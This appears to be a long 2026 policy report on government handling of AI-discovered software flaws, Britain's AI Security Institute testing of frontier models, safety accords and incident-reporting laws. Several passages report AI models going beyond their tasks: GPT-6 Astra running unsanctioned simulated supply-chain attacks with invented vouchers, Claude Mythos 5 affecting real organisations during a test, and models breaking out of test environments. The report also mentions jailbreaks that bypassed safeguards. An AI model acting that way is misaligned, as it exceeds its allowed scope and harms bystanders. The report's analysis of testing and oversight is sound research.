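Anthropic has used a stricter method for flaws it finds itself. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, Anthropic kept more than 99% of its April findings secret but published a hash, a short code computed from them. Nobody can work out the findings from the code, but Anthropic can later use it to prove what it knew and when.

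### What cloud providers can patch

If the faulty library is part of a database service that Amazon runs, Amazon's engineers can replace it throughout the service, and thousands of customers get the fix without doing anything. Customers who installed the library themselves on rented machines still have to update it, but the provider can warn them and sometimes filter out attacks until they do. Telling three companies early may therefore protect more systems in a day than a public advisory does in a month.

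The industry has coordinated repairs without the government before. In 2017 researchers found Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors of most computers. Chip makers and the largest cloud providers worked on repairs in secret for months. When the news broke in January 2018, Amazon said nearly all of its cloud machines were already protected, while several smaller hosting companies learned of the flaws from the press. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed American cyber officials until the flaws were public.

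A clearinghouse could have warned both the officials and the smaller hosts. But early notice is also a commercial advantage, and as long as the membership is secret, a small host cannot tell whether its larger competitors are getting it. The large providers may also prefer to put what they learn into their own security products. Resilient Cyber reported that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services launched rival AI security platforms in the same week as OpenAI.

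### Whether an intelligence agency could hold a flaw back

The NSA sometimes breaks into foreign networks through flaws that the software's maker does not know about. The agency advised on the clearinghouse, and its parent department, the Defense Department, helps run it. The administration has not said whether NSA staff can read incoming reports.

The main safeguard is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Under rules published in 2017, a board from about ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, weighs a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the software's users. The NSA serves as the board's secretariat. Flaws that officials discover through Gold Eagle's own scanning seem to fall under these rules. But once CISA has told the maintainers about a flaw, the board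 has little left to decide, because the maintainers can write a patch whether or not the NSA wants one.

The weak point is therefore the time between receiving a report and notifying the software's maker. No published rule seems to set a deadline for notifying the maker or to bar the NSA from using the flaw before a patch is released. K&L Gates also pointed out that Carnegie Mellon's institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. CISA's takeover of the hosting reduces this concern, but it also removes the independent custodian that the firm thought the government had chosen to win companies' trust.

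A long delay would be hard to hide because the bank's engineers also know about the flaw and can contact the maintainers directly if nothing happens. Short-term use of the flaw would be much harder to detect.

AI is also changing the value of secret flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery may reduce the number of flaws available to government hackers. If an American model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a Chinese one may find it a few months later, so keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone for long. But an agency with fewer flaws in stock may be more tempted to keep each new one secret.

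The NSA may never have held very many such flaws. At a hackers' conference in 2016, the researcher Jason Healey disputed the common belief that it held hundreds or thousands, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming flood of flaws found by AI requires changes to the equities process. A useful first change would be a published promise that Gold Eagle will tell the software's maker about a reported flaw within a few days and that nobody will use the flaw for spying.

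### The older channels

CISA already had a forum for this kind of cooperation, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it founded in 2021 to plan defences and share warnings with companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners. In January 2025 the collaborative published a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The White House did not mention the collaborative when it launched Gold Eagle, and the group's present state is hard to establish. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Trump has cut CISA's staff, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

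The NSA's channels look healthier, though the evidence comes mostly from its own website. In October the site still listed the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works mainly with defence contractors. In July the agency published advice with CISA and Japanese and Dutch bodies on how companies should work with outside researchers who find flaws (NSA, 2026). In October its "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently its AI Security Center under a new name, joined CAISI and others in advising organisations on AI-related incidents, according to a later NSA release.

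If the NSA becomes the easiest agency for companies to contact while CISA shrinks, more reports of unpatched flaws will go first to the NSA, which has the strongest reason of any agency to keep them secret.

### More flaws than repairs

Submissions to the CVE list rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, according to Just Security. The growth began before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but AI models have since added to it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed nearly 500 security bugs in one month, Resilient Cyber reported.

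Flaws found by AI may also be more severe than average. They are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to a Google analysis (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

Repairs lag far behind reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. In July, Luta Security put the total at 97 repairs for nearly 1,600 valid reports, or about 6%.

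Out-of-date records probably explain part of this gap. Luta Security also complained that Anthropic had not updated the count of repairs on its public dashboard since 22 May, and many of the reports must have been recent. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as Luta Security counted, about 70% would still be open.

Gold Eagle therefore has little to gain from finding more flaws, and would help more by deciding which ones matter and getting engineers to repair them. Participants at a July meeting of the body that runs the CVE list took a similar view, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). They said that more flaws do not automatically mean more risk, and that priorities should depend on how exposed and exploitable each flaw is.

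Other public services have already become more selective. Just Security reported that NIST now analyses only priority entries for its national database, such as flaws under active attack. CISA planned to end its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September, after telling federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

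Alex Stamos, who had organised the open letter against the Fable 5 controls, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing this work well and did not need the government's help. He is right that companies can find and confirm flaws, but they cannot see classified reports on which hospitals or power companies foreign hackers are preparing to attack. This is the best reason for officials to help decide which flaws to fix first.

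Staffing may be the hardest problem. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources, and Moussouris warned in August that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size. CISA has since taken over its own casework with a much reduced staff. If reports wait for weeks before anyone contacts the software's maker, reporting a flaw through Gold Eagle will delay its repair. CISA could avoid this by alerting the maker on the day a report arrives and ranking the report afterwards.

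Moussouris also urged officials to record a baseline so people could later judge whether the programme had helped. Officials do not appear to have published a baseline or any count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received and repaired.

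## Britain's AI Security Institute and the American request to test first

The British government consults OpenAI and Anthropic about new models mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a part of its science department that it set up in 2023. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

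Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see a model, but the leading developers voluntarily let it test theirs before release. In September 2026 it became clear that this access also depended on the US government, when the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) reportedly asked two companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

### Ties to the intelligence agencies

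AISI's closest partner in government is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). AISI consults the NCSC when it designs its hacking tests, and the two have published joint advice for defenders.

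The American order has the NSA judge models, which the agency also wants to use against foreign networks. Britain formally separates the two jobs by leaving the testing to AISI, a civilian research body. But GCHQ has the same reasons as the NSA to be interested in a model that can break into networks, and what AISI tells GCHQ is not public.

### A simulated attack on a company

CAISI's published hacking scores mostly come from separate tasks, such as attacking one flaw in a browser. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from beginning to end.

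In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results from a cyber range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with more money might have done better. But the network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

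AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find. It follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend, and the NCSC reviewed its design. From 10 to 13 November, AISI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the hacking safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

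| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own guesses about the network and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

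The result shows little about what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zero Energy also had no security team watching it, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A company with competent overnight security staff might notice an intruder well before 15 hours had passed. Still, the change in four months is very large. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July, failed every time on a range with no defenders, and its successors never failed.

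### What developers get back

The most practical benefit for a developer is a list of problems to fix. When AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI could block them before the general release. AISI can also support a developer's judgement. It said the Zero Energy results were consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, a rating that few people outside the company could have checked.

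Some of the feedback concerns what a model does without being told to. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it an ordinary hacking exercise to see whether it would attack unrelated software projects. Other language models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constantin (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It typically wrote malicious code for a project and invented people to submit and vouch for it.

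AISI then tried stating more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Developers can use that result immediately by changing the instructions they give the model. AISI warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work.

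AISI has also had an accident during testing. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 test runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice, and the safeguards were off. It published a report on 4 August and has since changed the practice. In October it published a further investigation on the same day that Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reviews the records of all nine runs.

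In exchange for this help, a developer has to accept bad publicity. After OpenAI let AISI test Astra, AISI published a 32-page report on how often the model attacked bystanders. Some companies would surely prefer CAISI's private feedback.

### Which models AISI did not receive

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time an Anthropic model had skipped AISI's pre-release testing, and that similar American bodies did get access.

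On 24 September, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

| Model | First launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
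|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only confirmed case. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover the three models launched on 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit. But neither company confirmed this, and AISI may have received some of these models before the request arrived.

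A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure American models were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official said the request applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for "every new frontier model". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House gave no statement on the record. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Anthropic's model.

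Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to include foreign partners. The Financial Times account suggests that Anthropic decided to leave AISI out, while Politico's suggests that Washington did. No report gives the date of ONCD's request, so it may have come after the launch. Even if it did, the export directive in June had given Anthropic strong reasons to ask officials before giving a Mythos model to any foreign body.

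The official's claim about a consistent policy is harder to assess. OpenAI released Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and AISI had tested Astra. That testing fits the policy if American officials had finished reviewing Astra first, which is possible because their review took place in August. Otherwise, the American government treated the two companies differently.

### The reversal in October

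The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this, and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, but "asked" is safer because nobody has reported a written order or a legal penalty.

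Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, which he said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was sensible because Britain had recovered its access through diplomacy, and Washington could withdraw its consent in another phone call.

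Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The best evidence that the US did reverse course is AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's launch, but the test does not show whether American testers had gone first.

No one has publicly confirmed that AISI later received Mythos 5.1, or that it tested Anthropic's November models before their release. On 1 December, AISI gave results only for OpenAI's models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

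### What a second government's test adds

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI had been running the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with years of earlier models. Such comparisons show how quickly models are improving, which tests of only the newest models cannot. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

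AISI also publishes its findings about American models, whereas CAISI has mostly published such findings as a by-product of its reports on Chinese models. While CAISI was under orders to stay quiet, British reports were the main government source on what GPT-6 Astra could do. AISI continued to publish during the dispute, releasing its report on Astra's simulated attacks four days after Politico's story.

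A second tester can also catch what the first one misses or plays down. Anthropic reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong, yet AISI had already demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of them. Strong safeguards can still have flaws, but anyone who heard only CAISI's opinion would have trusted these too much. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. A second tester has become more valuable since then, because AISI answers to a different government, which has less reason to protect American companies from embarrassment. But AISI's independence is limited, because it would lose most of its work if those companies stopped cooperating.

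### Why Washington might want to go first

The official reason for the American request was to secure American systems before anyone else had the model. If the NSA finds that a new model can break into software the Pentagon uses, it will want the software fixed before another tester finds the same weakness and perhaps writes about it. This worry is reasonable because AISI regularly publishes its results, but the two governments could address it by agreeing on when AISI publishes. AISI announced its GPT-6.2 Astra results about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model, when keeping its abilities secret would have done little good.

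Controlling who had access to the model was probably at least as important. By August the administration was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early access programmes, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Officials who wanted to approve each water company's access were unlikely to exempt a foreign government, even a friendly one.

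Every extra holder of a model adds some risk, and AISI's accident with Mythos 5 shows that a careful tester can do damage. But AISI is a small part of the problem. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Who tests first also matters because time before a launch is short. If American officials took the full 30 days suggested in the June order and OpenAI launched on day 31, AISI would be unable to test the model before release, even though nobody had refused to let it. AISI needed only four days for its November runs, so Washington could test first and still leave Britain enough time. Letting both governments test at once, as they did in 2024, would be better still because each could ask the developer about the other's findings before the launch.

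### Allies without a testing institute

Britain's effort to obtain Anthropic's models is the best-documented case of an allied government seeking access to Mythos. Narayan could offer a well-known institute and draw on a close intelligence relationship. A government without such an institute has less to offer a developer in return for early access. Narayan also wanted the models for defence. He announced a task force to protect government systems and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

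Such a government can still learn a good deal second-hand. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Public alerts like this reach everyone but give defenders little information about any particular model. They can also be premature. By November software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

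AISI's reports are more specific, and the NCSC turns them into advice. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning to all organisations. A cyber agency in Lisbon could learn from the two publications that a model can take over a fairly well-built network for a few hundred dollars or less, but not whether Portugal's tax system would survive the same attack. To find out, someone would have to run the model, with its safeguards off, against a copy of the system, and the agency would need permission from an American company and probably from the White House.

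Some allied bodies have gained access to models through the developers' own programmes. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. EU law gives officials in Brussels a separate claim to information. Glasswing members can look for flaws in their own software once Anthropic and American officials have agreed to admit them, whereas AISI's access lets British officials examine the model itself before the public can use it.

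## Public accords and legal duties to inform governments

Governments and companies kept most of their 2026 consultations private, but in the autumn AI companies signed two public documents on safety, one with President Trump and one with nine other governments. Neither document is a law. The European Union and California already require developers by law to report certain things to officials, and three proposals in Congress would create similar duties nationwide.

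### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google is the only one of the three big cloud providers among them.

The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Staff should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and make sure it doesn't break into other systems. A second internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

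In Mascellino's account, the reports go no further than the board. The account describes no obligation for a company to send an audit to the government, publish one or tell officials about an incident. The clause on break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems from test environments. Under the accord, the auditors and the board committee would learn of another such case, but officials would hear of it only if the company chose to tell them or another rule required it.

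Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That plan may have become the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced five days later.

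*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This sets a deadline for the accord's third layer, but nobody has reported a penalty for missing it. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer is also a poor substitute for a government tester, unless officials can read the results.

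### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November deals more directly with informing governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Some press reports put the totals at six states and ten companies.

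The US government and Meta did not sign. Of the big cloud providers, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, Google signed only the White House accord, and Amazon signed neither. Amazon therefore has not even a moral obligation under either document, although its warning about Fable 5 led to the year's most drastic government action.

Developers that signed in Paris committed to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to decline.

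The wording on incidents is weaker still. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. They will explore whether a new mechanism would help. The text, which the French presidency also published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), names no office to receive reports and sets no deadline or penalty. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, which is a fair description of its enforcement.

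The signatories also made a more useful promise, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes many of its results, so the promise would affect the companies most. It does not bind CAISI, whose results on American models would be the most valuable addition.

### Duties in force in Europe and California

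The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before the duties began. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but did not propose changing these dates.

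California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
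| Deadline for a first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Duties around release | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; give the AI Office a report on the model's risks | Publish a report on the model |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
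| What the public gets | Summaries of risk reports where needed for safety | The model reports and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |

A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. A single California fine would be too small to influence the timing of a major launch.

The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadlines. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 does, allowing two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents, but it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

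Both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. Under the EU Act, a serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Amazon's researchers caused none of these when they got past Fable 5's safeguards in a test, so Anthropic would not have had to file an incident report with the EU. It might have had to update its risk report if the bypass seriously undermined the case for the model's safety, but Anthropic denied that it did.

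California's definition is narrower. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, the developer must report a model that deceives it, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

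Axios reported that state laws do not cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. This is probably because the hack did not physically hurt anyone. The European code fits better because it covers serious cyberattacks involving a model, although OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply to an unreleased model. The August framework has no process for public incident reports, and Congress has not defined "incident".

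The AI Office must keep the information it receives from developers confidential. Article 78 of the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for what is strictly necessary, and to delete information it no longer needs. Europeans may therefore never hear of an incident, even if the developer reported it on time. The Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that adequately protects it.

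SB 53 likewise exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But state officials may share the reports with the federal government, which could then learn about an incident that no federal law required the developer to report.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One such choice is how readily the Office of Emergency Services accepts a company's view that an incident was not serious enough to report.

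### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues found that all three have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Trahan, a Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists further sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers of developer in that version:

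- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and report incidents.
- A large developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed private body to assess it continuously. About five companies would be in this tier.

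The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only inside the company. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and enforce the law alongside the federal government. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

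Trahan has since revised the bill, and some of these details may have changed. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is true of the government's control over launches, but a licensing law would also normally let a company challenge a refusal in court. OpenAI had no formal decision about GPT-5.6 to appeal.

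The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow.

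With evaluators inside the company, the government would no longer depend on a rival's phone call to learn about a flaw, and it could see what a model did months before launch, which the August framework's late reviews do not allow. However, the evaluators would work closely with the staff they were supposed to judge. The government would also have to find them, and CAISI already struggles to recruit. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, says CAISI's current budget is too small to assess models systematically.

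Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. It will almost certainly take longer, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help all three proposals, but Trump could still veto them.

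### What a cloud provider may or must report

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a company to report a risk merely because it hosts someone else's model. Microsoft has to report serious incidents involving its own most capable models, but it has no such duty for a Claude model it resells. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty or special right for hosts in any of the three proposals, and the reporting rules in the July FRONTIER Act are written for developers. President Biden's revoked order came closer to regulating companies as hosts, but it called for cloud providers to report on foreign customers rather than flaws in models.

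Cloud providers have some ways to raise a concern. California must provide a channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and nothing stops a cloud provider from using it. The EU AI Act lets companies that build a developer's model into their own AI systems complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. A cloud provider that had built such a system could complain, but a jailbreak alone would not prove a breach. The Paris Call promises confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders", a phrase that could plausibly cover a cloud provider's engineer.

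Amazon told officials about the bypass without any of these measures. A legal right to report would matter more to a smaller host whose contract with the developer forbade it to discuss test results. A duty to report would also make reports easier to interpret. If every host had to report a serious bypass within, say, three days, officials would have less reason to wonder why Amazon had raised this one, and Amazon would have had to report similar flaws in its own models and OpenAI's. Hosts might report every trivial bypass to protect themselves, so the law would need a threshold, perhaps based on a severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted with the cloud providers.

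### Fable 5 under the FRONTIER Act

If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic would almost certainly have been in the top tier, so a licensed verification body would already have been assessing its safety framework. Anthropic would also have published a report on Fable 5's abilities and risks by launch day. It would not have needed permission to launch, so the later argument about whether officials had approved the release would have mattered much less.

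Under the Act, Amazon's researchers would still have found the bypass and told Anthropic. The Act would not have required Andy Jassy to tell anyone in government, but he could still have mentioned the bypass on his call with the White House. Officials could then have sent him to the under secretary responsible for the Act instead of to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Whether Anthropic had to report the bypass would have depended on whether the definition of a critical safety incident included one that had done no harm. A definition like California's would not have included it.

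Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have considered an emergency order on Friday. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes a power to suspend or restrict models, including those a company uses internally. But Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, wrote that Commerce would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials have published no evidence that Amazon's bypass met that standard.

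Fable 5 would therefore probably have stayed on sale while the verification body repeated Amazon's requests on harder tasks and other companies' models. If those tests had gone badly, Lutnick could have suspended the model for everyone, without having to sort users by nationality. He could also have let Anthropic's foreign engineers work on a fix.

With a new law on frontier models, the officials who distrusted Anthropic over Mythos would still have had their other complaints. The law would not automatically have taken away the export power, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter. Anthropic would have had a better case against it in court, because it could have argued that Congress had set a test for suspending a dangerous model and that Lutnick was trying to avoid it.

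## What the law keeps secret and how the public found out

None of the three proposals in Congress has been enacted, so older laws determine how much the public learns when officials consult a company about a model. Congress passed most of those laws with laboratory research, weapons exports or computer intrusions in mind, and they apply awkwardly to a phone call between officials and a company about a jailbreak.

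### Classified and commercial information

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government produced, owns or controls it, its release could damage national security, and it concerns a listed subject such as intelligence or the weaknesses of important systems. OpenAI may therefore publish what its own staff discovered about a model, even if the government classifies an NSA report on the same weakness. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

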